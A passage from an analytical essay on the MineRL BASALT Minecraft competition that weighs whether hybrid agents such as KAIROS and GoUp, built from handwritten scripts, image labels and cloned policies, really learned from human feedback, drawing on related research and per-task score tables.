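where the sum runs over all options in *C*. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost never make a mistake. The robot starts with several guesses about *r* and uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards those that make the observed choice likely.

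Jeon and colleagues' table of feedback types includes demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, language and the off switch, but not code that controls the robot directly. The formula can still cover such code. The options are the programs a designer could have written, and the grounding maps each program to what the agent does when running it.

Suppose an observer doesn't know whether FindCave requires the agent to end inside a cave or in front of one. The designer can write a program that throws the snowball when the label is "inside cave", or one that throws it when the label is "cave". Each program is worth 1 if it matches the designer's aim and 0 if it doesn't. With β = 3, the designer writes the matching program with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 95%. An observer who thought the two aims equally likely before reading KAIROS's code would then be about 95% sure that the agent has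 to end inside the cave.

KAIROS's agent makes no such inference and just runs the code. The closest thing to handwritten code in Jeon and colleagues' table is the proxy reward, a reward function that an expert wrote with certain training environments in mind. They advise that the robot should treat it as evidence of the true reward rather than take it at face value, remain uncertain about the rest, and act more cautiously in places the expert hadn't considered. KAIROS's agent lacks this uncertainty, so it keeps running its building sequence after a bump in the ground has already spoiled the pen.

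A supporter can reply that Shah and colleagues count imitation as learning from human feedback, even though behavioural cloning doesn't infer a reward either. This is fair, so inferring a reward can't be the test. But a cloned policy has to produce actions for images that weren't in the demonstrations, and it gets that ability from training. A programmer who writes a rule has already decided which situations it covers, and the agent adds nothing. Although handwritten code is human feedback in the organisers' sense, an agent that runs it isn't learning.

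Fitting the formula is also a weak test, since almost anything a person does deliberately is a choice among options. Jeon and colleagues expected their framework to cover many, but not all, types of feedback. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), the reviewers first questioned whether the framework changed anyone's understanding of the problem, but later agreed that it helps researchers compare types of feedback.

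The framework better supports another part of the case for the hybrids, that several kinds of human input are better than one. If two signals are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply. A second piece of evidence as strong as the one in the FindCave example would raise the observer's confidence from 95% to 99.8%. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at the start, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. KAIROS combined demonstrations with labels for a different reason. Its members found that cloning the demonstrations end to end didn't produce a good agent, so they used the two kinds of input to train separate parts of an agent.

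### What the contest rewarded

The organisers' rules support the hybrids' case. Looking back on 2021, Shah and colleagues wrote that they could keep the rules relaxed because "any method of solving the task would count as progress". They had argued in the proposal that the contest should impose as few restrictions as possible, since engineers face none on how they build AI systems in the real world. By that standard, KAIROS and GoUp won legitimately.

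The remark is about solving tasks, though, and a contest that accepts any method can't show which method a winner relied on. The organisers had expected that entrants would need to use and improve techniques for learning from human feedback to perform well. If they were right, a high score was evidence of such learning, but not if scripts could earn one on their own. Their retrospective describes the entries as a diverse range of algorithms for learning from human feedback, but all four members of KAIROS co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent assessment of that team.

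KAIROS also won the prize for the most human-like agent, worth $500 on top of the $5,000 for first place. The judges watched pairs of videos as they did for the main ranking, but chose the agent that behaved more like a person. Watkins told Young that the team had approached the contest as if the goal were to make a robot act like a human.

The prize may not be strong support for the case, because the team's later test suggests that much of the agent's human-like behaviour didn't come from its learned parts. Goecks and colleagues found that judges rated a version of the agent with scripted random movement almost as human-like as the full agent, and both well above an agent trained only by cloning. They attributed the cloned agent's poor rating to its lack of the scripted routine for escaping from water and other obstacles. An agent that gets stuck looks unlike a person, even if it learned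 all its behaviour from people. The scripted-movement version still used the image labels and the recorded building sequences, so human data may have contributed to its rating.

### Labels chosen to fit the plan

The labels are the best evidence that the hybrids received extra human input, but the designer limited what that input could convey. KAIROS's classes were chosen to supply the information its state machine needed. Labellers could report that an image showed the inside of a cave, but not that the agent should stop there or that some caves are better than others, because the designer had already settled those questions. In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues contrast learning from human feedback with training on "a labeled dataset with a predefined set of categories", which is a fair description of KAIROS's classifier. They wanted a learning signal that could change as people's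 understanding of the task changed.

The natural reply is that the division into steps is also human knowledge, which someone has to supply. Recent robotics research supports a stronger reply by showing that an agent with this architecture can learn much of the division itself. In this approach, called neuro-symbolic imitation learning, neural networks control the movements, and a symbolic part made of explicit facts and rules plans the order of the steps.

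Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, note that engineers usually have to design the symbols by hand, as KAIROS's team did. Their system starts from demonstrations of whole tasks by a simulated robot arm. It groups positions and other features from the demonstrations into candidate facts, such as "one cube is on top of another", and keeps a set that divides the demonstrations into useful stages without making the rules too complicated. It then works out what must be true before each kind of change and what becomes true afterwards. It cuts the demonstrations at these changes and trains one network for each kind of step by behavioural cloning, showing each network only the objects relevant to its step. In KAIROS's terms, the system learns both the labels and the state machine from the demonstrations. Keller and colleagues report that, in three simulated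 environments, it needed less data and generalised better than the methods they compared it with.

In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025) ask a little more of the human teacher, who demonstrates single skills, such as moving a block, names each skill, and says which before-and-after pictures show the same situation. The system uses this information to build a graph in which the points are situations and the links are skills. A solver then searches for the simplest set of planning rules that would produce the same graph.

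The researchers tested the system on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The system solved the puzzle reliably, and on a simpler stacking task it came close to 100% success with as few as five skill demonstrations. Networks that imitated complete solutions, including hierarchical versions in which one network directed others, never solved the puzzle, even with 500 demonstrations.

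Comparing five with 500 overstates the saving, because the teacher had already divided the demonstrations into skills, named them and matched the pictures. But the hybrids' supporters see this work as part of their case, because a few well-chosen human judgements about the structure of a task replaced a very large number of recordings.

The result is harder to apply to BASALT. Lorang and colleagues gave their robots the position and orientation of every object, with noise added in the demonstrations, whereas a Minecraft agent has only the image. Their method assumes a complete graph without errors, and they had not yet tried it with real human demonstrations. Towers of Hanoi also has exact rules, unlike the BASALT task of making a scenic waterfall. These experiments support the hybrid architecture, but KAIROS's plan was still handwritten rather than learned.

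### Replaying a human's building actions

Another objection is that KAIROS's agent built pens and houses by playing back a player's actions, which is literal imitation but hardly a skill by the standards of the robotics work. Keller and colleagues argue that a robot that has learned to put a cup on a tray should be able to put it in different places, depending on the circumstances. Their system therefore learns a range of acceptable end positions for each skill, and a separate network steers towards the chosen one.

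KAIROS's defenders can answer that the agent adapted the building to its surroundings through its learned parts, which decided where and when to build by walking through the village and recognising open ground. The recording also carries over to new places because key presses and camera turns are relative to the agent. The same sequence therefore produces the same pen on any flat site, whichever way the agent faces. Lorang and colleagues get a similar benefit by giving their networks positions measured from the robot's gripper, so a skill doesn't depend on where on the table it takes place.

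This defence works better for the animal pen, where one standard design will do in any village, than for the house, which has to match the village around it. A player who builds one house in a desert village and another in a snowy one shows how materials depend on the surroundings, but a single recording contains only one choice of materials. The defence doesn't apply to GoUp's scripted house, because the agent wasn't replaying a recording of human play.

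## The case that demonstrations alone fell short

BASALT's organisers wanted to find out whether people can convey a task to an agent without formalising it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, seven of whose members helped launch the contest, wrote in its notice *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) that the agent's goal "must be communicated through demonstrations, preferences, or some other form of human feedback".

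The hybrid teams may seem to have formalised the tasks anyway. They wrote no reward function, but their code set the order of the stages, the conditions for moving on and when the task was complete. A reward function for FindCave might give one point for being inside a cave, and KAIROS's code ended the episode when the classifier's output was "inside cave". In both cases a person codes the goal, so the agent doesn't have to work it out from the recordings.

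People who take this view can accept that code is a kind of human feedback, but they object that the contest tested whether demonstrations and similar signals could replace a formal specification, and that the winners supplied such a specification.

### Where the goal of each task came from

One can find which part of an agent contains its goal by changing a part and seeing whether the agent pursues something else. If KAIROS had replaced "inside cave" with "at the top" in the FindCave code, the agent would have ended its episodes on mountain tops, without any change to its two networks. Training the navigation policy on recordings of another task would probably have made the agent worse at finding caves, but it would still have ended the episode only once it was inside one.

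Goecks and colleagues built a version with scripted random movement for their later test, which comes close to the second change. It kept the same goals and stages in all four tasks. GoUp's agent provides similar evidence. The team fine-tuned VPT on the FindCave videos, so in the other three tasks the agent apparently moved using a model trained on people looking for caves. GoUp took images to label from recordings of the other tasks, but those recordings don't appear in the account of how it trained the movement model.

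The table shows where KAIROS's agent got its information about each goal, going by the team's published steps.

| Task | From demonstrations | From labels | From code | Not explicitly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Where people walk when looking for a cave | What the inside of a cave looks like | Being inside a cave completes the task | Little of importance |
| MakeWaterfall | Where people climb | What a mountain top looks like | Add height, pour the water, move away, take the picture | Whether the waterfall is beautiful and the picture scenic |
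| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Where people walk in a village; one pen to copy | What flat ground and animals look like | Build the pen, fetch animals, leave, end | Building next to a house; two animals of one kind; sparing the village |
| BuildVillageHouse | Where people walk in a village; one house to copy | What flat ground looks like | Build, move away, turn round, end | The village's style; sparing the village |

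The last column contains most of the requirements that made the tasks hard to formalise. The navigation policy may have learned to meet some of them, for instance by keeping the agent near houses, but the code didn't check whether they were met. About a tenth of KAIROS's labels marked a good view of a waterfall, a pen or a house, but the published steps use none of these labels.

In MakeWaterfall, the designer even wrote an aesthetic choice into the code, making the agent stack extra blocks before pouring the water so that the waterfall would be taller. The objection applies less to voggite, whose code only adjusted a trained policy.

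### A house in the style of the village

BuildVillageHouse is the clearest example of a requirement that the scripts left out. Milani and colleagues reproduce the full task description, which places the agent in a village in a random biome, a region with its own climate and landscape. The house should match the village's style, although the organisers said they were more interested in slight deviations than in an exact copy. The agent starts with building materials for several biomes, so it has to look at the village to choose the right ones.

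A fixed building sequence makes no such choice. If *v* is the style of the village and *h* is the house the agent builds, then

P(*h* | *v*) = P(*h*),

which means that the village has no influence on the house. If villages came in five equally common styles, the agent would match the village at most one time in five, even if it placed every block perfectly.

The recordings contained information about style, because people had built houses in different villages after reading the same request. If the houses were spread evenly over five styles, the 40 to 80 recordings from 2021 would give 8 to 16 houses per style, and the 778 episodes from 2022 would give about 156. It is unclear whether a network could have learned to match styles from so few examples, but an agent that replays one recording can't learn to do so.

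Milani and colleagues don't mention any step in which GoUp's agent chose materials to suit the village. It still had the best house score of any agent in 2022, which the judging method helps explain. Judges compared two videos at a time, and an agent that puts up walls and a door will usually beat one that scatters blocks, whatever the village looks like. Style could decide a comparison only if both agents had built something like a house.

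A hybrid team could have fixed this by labelling pictures of villages by type and recording one house for each. The agent's houses would then have matched far more villages, but only because a person had listed the types and chosen a house for each. The agent still wouldn't have produced the slight deviations the organisers wanted.

### What the organisers said about hard-coding

The organisers had considered hand-coded entries before the first contest. In an online discussion of the new benchmark, *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, a commenter found the contest less interesting because it allowed handcrafted reward functions and heuristics (rules of thumb written as code). An organiser replied that these wouldn't perform well unless a team spent a huge amount of time on them. The organiser was less sure about heuristics, and said the four tasks might be simple enough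 for them, but still predicted that "heuristics won't suffice either".

One obstacle was that agents had to work from the image. A rule such as "stop inside a cave" is easy to write, but a program can't easily detect from raw pixels whether the agent is in a cave. The commenter asked whether a team could have the game generate many pictures of trees, train a network to recognise them and build that network into the agent. The organiser said no, because the competition rules prohibited taking extra information from the game. The competition did allow people to label images by hand, and KAIROS and GoUp both did this to build classifiers whose output handwritten rules could use.

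The prediction was wrong about which agents would win, since both winning agents needed heuristics. It holds up better as a claim about solving the tasks, because judges in 2022 still rated human players far above every agent. The winners also combined their heuristics with trained networks, so their wins don't show that heuristics alone would have been enough.

Shah and colleagues let teams use different training code for each task and relied on the number of tasks to discourage hard-coding, but four tasks turned out to be too few. KAIROS's published plans for all four contain 16 steps in total, and the team could reuse its labels across tasks. The team's lead also came mostly from one task, MakeWaterfall.

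Obsidian, the runner-up in 2021, entered the kind of agent the organisers had hoped for. According to Shah and colleagues, it used the same method for every task and changed only the available items, a few settings and the length of training. It finished close behind KAIROS, and the organisers thought a second round of judging might have reordered the top three. So the scoring didn't put general methods at much of a disadvantage, even though it didn't prevent an entry with task-specific code from winning.

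Milani and colleagues conceded that entries can place high without following a contest's intent. They wrote that strict rules can prevent this, but that organisers then have to check every entry and keep explaining what the rules allow. BASALT instead allowed any method and paid separately for interesting research, with each of five advisers choosing a team to receive $1,000.

None of the five advisers chose GoUp. Two chose UniTeam, which copied human actions from the most similar recorded situations, and two chose KABasalt, which aimed to learn a reward model from human preferences. One chose KAIROS, which had switched to learning from demonstrations and preferences and placed low. Milani and colleagues praised KAIROS for following the contest's intent closely. They didn't single out GoUp for failing to do so, and the advisers generally favoured elegant and ambitious ideas, so the votes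 are only weak evidence of the advisers' views on scripts.

### Not inferring the goal, or not being able to reach it

The claim that demonstrations fell short can mean two things. An agent may fail to infer the goal, so that it aims at the wrong thing or at nothing in particular. Or it may infer the goal but lack the skill to reach it. Only the first is a failure of task specification, because a better description of the goal wouldn't fix a lack of skill.

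A cloned network has no separate list of goals to inspect, so the difference has to show in its behaviour. An agent that has inferred the goal should keep trying until the task is done, then stop. The organisers' 2021 baseline went near waterfalls but rarely made one. It may have learned that the goal was to be near a waterfall, or it may have learned the right goal but hardly ever produced the rare action of pouring water.

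Researchers could distinguish a missing skill from a missing goal by supplying one at a time. To test for a missing skill, they could add a single action that always builds a good fence. If the cloned agent uses it at a sensible place and time, the demonstrations conveyed the goal and the agent lacked only the skill. To test for a missing goal, they could leave the agent's skills unchanged and add a signal that shows whether the current stage is finished. A large improvement would suggest that the agent could already do the work but couldn't tell what remained.

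Another test is to train a model on the same recordings to judge attempts, which takes no skill at playing. NotYourRL's reward model came close to this test in 2021, but the team's automatic rankings always favoured human clips, so the model could do well by recognising human play. Shah and colleagues suspected that the examples contained too little information about the task. A better test would use two clips that differ only in whether the player met the goal, such as one ending at the mouth of a cave and one ending inside it.

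The 2022 judges also answered questions about parts of each task, which helps show where some agents failed. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of human players, but did poorly at choosing a good location and taking a good photograph. The scripts did well on the step that a programmer can specify exactly, but badly on those that depend on taste. In FindCave, the agent searched in reasonable places but struggled to find caves, and Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector may have been the problem.

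Whether a detector failure counts as a failure of execution or of goal inference depends on the agent. GoUp's code already contained the goal, so its detector failure was one of execution. For a purely cloned agent, recognising that it has reached the goal is a large part of inferring the goal.

### Ending the episode and placing blocks

Ending the episode looks like a problem of inferring the goal, because the action takes almost no skill. In 2022 the agent only had to press Escape. If it pressed Escape in an open field, it had misjudged when the task was complete.

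The demonstrations are also unclear about when a task is finished. Milani and colleagues counted a demonstration as successful if the player ended the episode deliberately, and by that measure 7% of the FindCave episodes and 8% of the house episodes were unsuccessful. Some players made a waterfall and stared at it until time ran out. One FindCave player pressed Escape within two seconds, probably by accident. Milani and colleagues estimate that such oddities affect less than 1% of the data. Escape also closes the inventory, so a player who presses it may only have finished choosing an item. Partly for this reason, the organisers found no fully reliable way to detect where episodes ended.

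An agent that has learned something about when to end an episode can still end it too early. If an agent ignored the image and pressed Escape at the average rate in the FindCave recordings, about once in 1,200 steps, its chance of getting through the first minute would be (1 − 1/1200)^1200, or about 37%. A better agent might be more likely to press Escape inside a cave, but even a small probability of pressing it elsewhere would add up over hundreds of steps.

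Obsidian dealt with this by letting its agent end an episode only when the probability it assigned to ending exceeded a threshold. A person added that rule to an entry that otherwise relied on imitating the official demonstrations. The rule isn't specific to caves or waterfalls, so it can work only if the network has learned to assign ending a higher probability in the right situations. Obsidian had the best FindCave score in 2021, which suggests that its agent had learned some of this from the demonstrations.

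Obsidian's result also shows that behavioural cloning can fail for reasons other than the demonstrations themselves. The team used IQ-Learn, which learns from demonstrations how good each action is in the long run, and so implicitly learns a reward as well as a policy. The agent also practised in the game during training. With this training and its memory, it learned the MakeWaterfall ending that KAIROS had scripted. KAIROS's team couldn't get good results from cloning whole tasks, but the recordings may still have contained the necessary information.

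Placing blocks looks more like a problem of execution. Milani and colleagues used right mouse clicks as a rough count of blocks placed, and found about 180 per episode in the house task, against 20 to 40 in the waterfall and pen tasks. If an agent placed each block correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would have a 74% chance of placing 30 blocks without a mistake, but only a 16% chance of placing 180. The real odds are better because players can break a misplaced block and try again. Still, an agent could learn roughly what a house should look like and fail to build one.

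An agent that starts a fence in a sensible place but leaves gaps in it has probably inferred the goal and failed to carry it out, while one that never places a block may have failed at either. In the 2022 retrospective, Milani and colleagues report that the agents could all move around the world and differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherent their actions were, which suggests that the problem was execution. KAIROS used scripting because it had too few examples to learn from, which also suggests a problem with execution.

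The objection is therefore stronger for the rules that ended episodes than for the building routines. KAIROS's recorded fence doesn't show that the demonstrations failed to convey what a pen is. Its recorded house is a mixed case. Playback supplied the skill of placing blocks, but it also fixed the design, which the agent should have chosen to suit the village.

### Using more than one channel

Supporters of the hybrids can reply that people rarely teach a real task in only one way. An employer may show a new worker how to do a job, give them a checklist and correct their mistakes. An organiser made a similar point in the online discussion after the commenter suggested keeping the tasks secret from the designers, so that the agent would have to learn them entirely from demonstrations or a description. The organiser answered that designers know the task in advance when they deploy real systems.

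The shortcomings of demonstrations alone are a good argument against disqualifying entries that use code. The organisers had never proposed demonstrations as the only form of human feedback. A factory that needs a robot for one known job has no reason to make the robot infer a rule that an engineer can write in one line of code.

The reply is weaker when designers can't foresee the situations an agent will face. The 2021 proposal gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she then couldn't pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out first. Shah and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hesitate, so it has to learn from people when to ask. They also hoped that Minecraft agents would eventually carry out arbitrary instructions on public servers, where a programmer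 couldn't write a state machine for every request. The commenter said that the lax rules wouldn't matter in such a contest.

Code can also be part of a system that learns what people want. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, describes a method that turns preferences expressed in unrestricted language into reward code, which an agent can then use for reinforcement learning. The agent's goal is still written in code, as in KAIROS, but the code is based on people's stated preferences and can change with them. KAIROS combined several kinds of human input, but its demonstrations and labels couldn't change the order of the stages or the rule for ending an episode. If the demonstrations had shown players ending FindCave at the mouth of a cave, KAIROS's agent would still have waited until it was inside to end the episode.

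## The case that scripts made up for scarce data and computing power

A third view is that BASALT wasn't a fair test of human demonstrations, because no team had enough recordings or computing time to find out what demonstrations can teach an agent. The argument is that scripts filled gaps that more recordings or more computing time would have closed, so the hybrids' success is weak evidence about demonstrations. This view disagrees both with supporters who credit the hybrids with learning from people and with critics who say demonstrations fell short, since both groups treat the test as fair.

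### Why KAIROS gave up on end-to-end training

Goecks and colleagues ruled out three ways of training a whole agent. They considered reinforcement learning infeasible because the contest had no reward signal and limited computing time. Cloning the full demonstrations produced poor agents, which they attributed to having too few recordings, some of which didn't complete the task. They also tried GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), but found it infeasible because of the large image inputs and the time limit.

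GAIL trains two networks against each other. One controls the agent, and the other learns to tell the agent's play from human play. The agent earns a reward when the second network classifies its play as human. The demonstrations supply the missing reward, but the agent has to keep playing to produce new attempts for comparison. Four days of computing for four tasks comes to one day per task. At Minecraft's normal speed, one copy of the game runs about 1.7 million steps a day (24 × 3,600 × 20), enough for 480 full-length attempts at FindCave. Running several copies would help, but the same machine also had to train the networks.

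The lack of a reward differs from the other two obstacles because even with unlimited computing time, an agent would still have had no score to maximise. That part of KAIROS's explanation fits the view that the tasks were hard to specify at least as well as it fits the view that data and computing power were scarce.

Obsidian finished a close second with the same recordings and limits, which also restricts what KAIROS's experience can prove. According to Shah and colleagues, obsidian's IQ-Learn method needs only one training loop where GAIL needs nested ones, and improves on GAIL "by orders of magnitude". Divyansh Garg, who led the work on IQ-Learn, co-wrote that account, but the leaderboard supports the more modest claim that the method was practical. There were too few recordings for plain cloning and too little time for GAIL, but a better learning method could do more with the same recordings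 and time.

### One FindCave demonstration in numbers

KAIROS learned to walk from the same recordings that were too few to learn the whole task from. Supporters of the scarcity view explain this by how often each action occurs. The average FindCave demonstration in the 2022 data has about 1,200 steps. The split of those steps below is invented for illustration, and its rows overlap because a player can do several things at once.

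| Action | Steps in one demonstration | Steps in 60 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forwards | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Turning the camera | 400 | 24,000 |
| Jumping | 60 | 3,600 |
| Ending the episode | 1 | 60 |

The 60,000 walking steps contain much less information than 60,000 unrelated frames would, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. Even so, 60 walks include a great many slopes, trees and ponds, while their endings include at most 60 caves.

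The training objective widens the gap. Behavioural cloning minimises a loss, the sum of −log π(*a* | *o*) over all steps. Take an agent that ignores the image and guesses each action at its average rate. Using natural logarithms, its loss on the decision to end the episode, over one demonstration, is

ln 1,200 + 1,199 × ln(1,200/1,199) ≈ 8.1.

Its loss on the decision to walk forwards is

1,000 × ln(1,200/1,000) + 200 × ln(1,200/200) ≈ 541.

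Learning exactly when to stop could therefore lower the loss by at most 8.1. A 1.5% improvement in predicting when the player walks would lower it by the same amount but would be barely noticeable, while learning when to stop may determine whether the agent completes the task.

Rare actions are hard to learn because they make up a small share of the training steps and have few examples. More recordings add examples but don't raise the share. With 100 times as many demonstrations, ending the episode would still be one step in 1,200. A team can compensate for the small share without new data by giving rare actions more weight in training, as voggite did, but new examples have to come from people. KAIROS got them by having people label images, because a player who spends three seconds in a cave provides 60 images of its interior but only one example of ending the episode.

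This account fits building less well. Milani and colleagues counted roughly 180 right-clicks per house, so 40 to 80 recordings would contain 7,200 to 14,400 clicks, most of them placing blocks. But KAIROS had at most 80 whole houses, each a long sequence with its own design. A shortage of complete plans can still explain why the team replayed a recording.

### Rare actions in an earlier Minecraft agent

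An entry in the 2019 MineRL Diamond contest provides a more direct test. The agent was trained only by behavioural cloning and came fifth among ten finalists (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020, *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*). In the demonstrations used to train it, players placed an object in about 0.5% of steps and crafted one in about 0.1%, although advancing in the game requires both.

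The cloned agent reliably gathered wood and made a crafting table but rarely placed the table, even when it needed to do so before making anything else. After the contest, the team hard-coded the crafting actions and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The average reward rose by 30%, 37% and 92% in three agents trained with identical code. A small script for rare actions substantially improved an agent that had learned the common ones, as would be expected if scripts made up for scarce data and computing power.

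In the same work, however, crafting a wooden pickaxe made up only about 0.01% of the data, yet the agents consistently gave it a probability above 50% when they had the materials. This is probably because the network received the inventory as numbers, connected directly to the choice of action, which made the right moment to craft easy to recognise. An action's rarity probably matters less when its cue is this clear, whereas an agent in FindCave has to recognise a cave from pixels.

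Kanervisto and colleagues also tried giving rare actions more weight and discarding steps that contained only common ones, but neither improved the results. At least one of these changes should have helped if the main problem was that rare actions made up a small share of the training steps. That neither did suggests that there were too few examples of rare actions, or that the cause was something other than rarity.

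If the argument is right, an agent with a scripted ending should clearly beat a cloned one at FindCave, which consists of walking and one rare action. In KAIROS's later test, however, judges rated the hybrid at 25.1 and the cloned agent at 24.3, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 on each. If neither agent often reached a cave, though, the judges had few chances to see the scripted ending make a difference.

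### Sutton's bitter lesson

The scarcity view is a small-scale version of a well-known argument about the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which "always helps in the short term". Progress then levels off, he says, and general methods that can use far more computing power overtake the hand-built ones. His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, researchers had worked on programs that captured human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search.

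Sutton lists searching for edges among the early approaches to vision that researchers have since discarded. GoUp's agent took almost exactly this approach when it lined up its house by the edges of Minecraft's blocks.

Sutton thinks researchers make this mistake because they work as if computing power were constant, when much more becomes available in slightly longer than a typical project. In BASALT it was constant, because the organisers capped it, partly so that the contest wouldn't simply go to "the team that trains the largest network with the most human feedback", as Shah and colleagues wrote in their proposal. The 2021 schedule also gave entrants just over three months. Sutton says that with fixed computing power, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve. The hybrids' wins therefore don't contradict his essay, but they don't support its claim about the long run either,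 since a contest with fixed computing power can't test it.

His examples also differ from BASALT in where the training signal comes from. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game, so more computing power produces more experience to learn from. But more computing power can't show whether a person would find a waterfall scenic. People have to provide that information, and their time doesn't get cheaper as chips improve.

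Pretraining on online video, as in VPT, partly avoids this problem by using recordings that people had already made for other reasons. Such videos show plenty of walking and building, but they wouldn't show anyone pressing Escape to end a BASALT episode, because the contest invented that use of the key.

### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He argues that learning from huge datasets moves human work elsewhere without removing it, because people still have to design the network, collect the examples and choose the labels. He calls it "sleight of hand" to count only the knowledge that engineers write into the program, and wants researchers to compare everything each solution requires.

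KAIROS's approach seems to have needed relatively little human effort. Its FindCave script had one condition and a short throwing routine, and relied on a classifier that served all four tasks. The 2022 organisers' FindCave recordings took 91 hours of play. If a cloned agent trained on them learned to stop in caves without a script, people would still have supplied that knowledge through those hours of play.

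For BASALT, though, the kind of work people do matters. A player can show what a house in the style of a village looks like without being able to write down a rule for it. Replacing a programmer's work with players' work would therefore be progress towards the organisers' aim, even if the total hours went up.

Brooks also argues that people can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from enormous datasets, which is harder to reconcile with the scarcity view. Someone who knows Minecraft could probably watch five FindCave recordings and understand that the player is meant to stop inside a cave. Forty recordings are scarce only for a learner that doesn't already know what caves are or why anyone would look for one. Scripts and labels gave the hybrids some of that background, and pretraining is another way to provide it.

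### What should happen as data grows

If teams used scripts because data and computing power were scarce, scripts should become unnecessary as both increase, first for the most common behaviour. The table compares 60 recordings per task, a typical number for 2021, with the 2022 data. Its figures are based on the illustrative walking figure above and Milani and colleagues' counts, with one pour assumed per waterfall recording and one house per house recording.

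| Behaviour | Examples in 60 recordings | Examples in the 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forwards in FindCave | 60,000 steps | 5.5 million steps |
| Placing blocks in the house task | 10,800 | 140,000 |
| Ending FindCave deliberately | Up to 60 | 5,100 |
| Pouring the water | Up to 60 | 4,200 |
| Building a whole house | Up to 60 | Up to 778 |

If scripts made up for scarce data and computing power, navigation should need them least, followed by placing single blocks. Scripts should last longest for pouring water, ending the episode and planning a whole house. The split between scripted and learned tasks in KAIROS's 2021 agent matches this order, but this explanation was partly meant to account for that agent, so later systems with larger pretrained models are a better test.

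More recordings help only if a team has time to use them. The 2022 data contains 26 million frames, and a single graphics card would have to process about 75 frames a second without a break to go through them once in the four days allowed. A 2022 entry that still needed scripts could therefore have lacked computing power even with plenty of data.

A commenter on Brooks's post predicted the opposite, that the best systems "will always combine knowledge engineering with brute force", because some constraints are easier to build in and others are easier to teach by example. If that is right, the scripts in the best agents will change as data grows but won't disappear.

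The scarcity view would be weaker if scripts disappeared first from rare actions and last from walking. It would also be weaker if a purely learned agent matched the hybrids on every task using only the 2021 recordings and time limits, because that would mean the learning method had been the obstacle. Obsidian came close to this overall, but it still needed a handwritten threshold to keep its agent from ending episodes too early. Ending the episode is one of the places where scripts should last longest if the scarcity view is right.

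This case would be weakened most by an agent that had thousands of examples of a rare action, and enough computing power to learn from them, but still couldn't perform it at the right time without a script. The demonstrations would then be the more likely cause of the failure. The test needs a number of examples fixed in advance, because a defender could otherwise always answer that the agent needed more data. KAIROS trained a classifier on roughly 850 images of cave interiors and let it end episodes. If an agent trained on 5,100 deliberate endings, each given extra weight, still stopped in open fields, it would be hard to attribute the failure to scarce data.

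## Which parts of the agents earned their scores

KAIROS won in 2021 because of one task, MakeWaterfall. Shah and colleagues published each team's score on each task, where 0 is the average of the ten teams and the organisers' cloning baseline. The last column below leaves out MakeWaterfall.

| Entry | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average | Average without MakeWaterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
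| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Six other teams | −0.60 to 0.10 | −0.76 to 0.18 | −1.12 to −0.03 | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.49 to −0.10 | −0.40 to −0.09 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

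Without MakeWaterfall, KAIROS would have come fourth, slightly ahead of the baseline. The baseline was a plain cloned agent with no labels, scripts or state machine, so KAIROS's lead over it roughly shows how much those parts added on each task. That lead was 3.24 in MakeWaterfall, 0.19 in the animal pen task, 0.06 in the house task and 0.03 in FindCave.

The animal pen task used every part of KAIROS's agent, including the map of where it had seen animals, yet the agent scored barely above average on it. The agent scored below average on FindCave, the task that depended most directly on the state classifier. For MakeWaterfall, the agent had to reach a mountain top and then run a short script, which could hardly fail because water flows downhill wherever the agent pours it. The pen task was harder to script because the fence has to close and the animals have to follow the agent.

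### Two rivals trained by imitation

Obsidian and NotYourRL took second and third place with agents that learned whole tasks by imitation, and each scored higher than KAIROS on three of the four tasks.

Obsidian used IQ-Learn to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Shah and colleagues say this memory let the agent swim, for example, which requires repeating the same action over many steps. KAIROS instead wrote a subroutine to get its agent out of water. Training on longer stretches of play was particularly useful in MakeWaterfall, where Obsidian's agent needed memory to stay near the waterfall it had made.

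Even so, obsidian scored 0.21 on that task, far below KAIROS's 2.81. Shah and colleagues don't report how often each agent made a waterfall. Obsidian's agent may have poured the water less reliably, or judges may have preferred the taller waterfalls that KAIROS's script produced.

NotYourRL's final agent was a Q-network, which gives each available action a value and picks the action with the highest one. Such networks usually learn from a reward signal, but this one learned from a loss that pushed it to rank the human's action first. It had the best animal pen score of 2021, well ahead of KAIROS's agent, which built the fence from a recording and lured the animals with a script.

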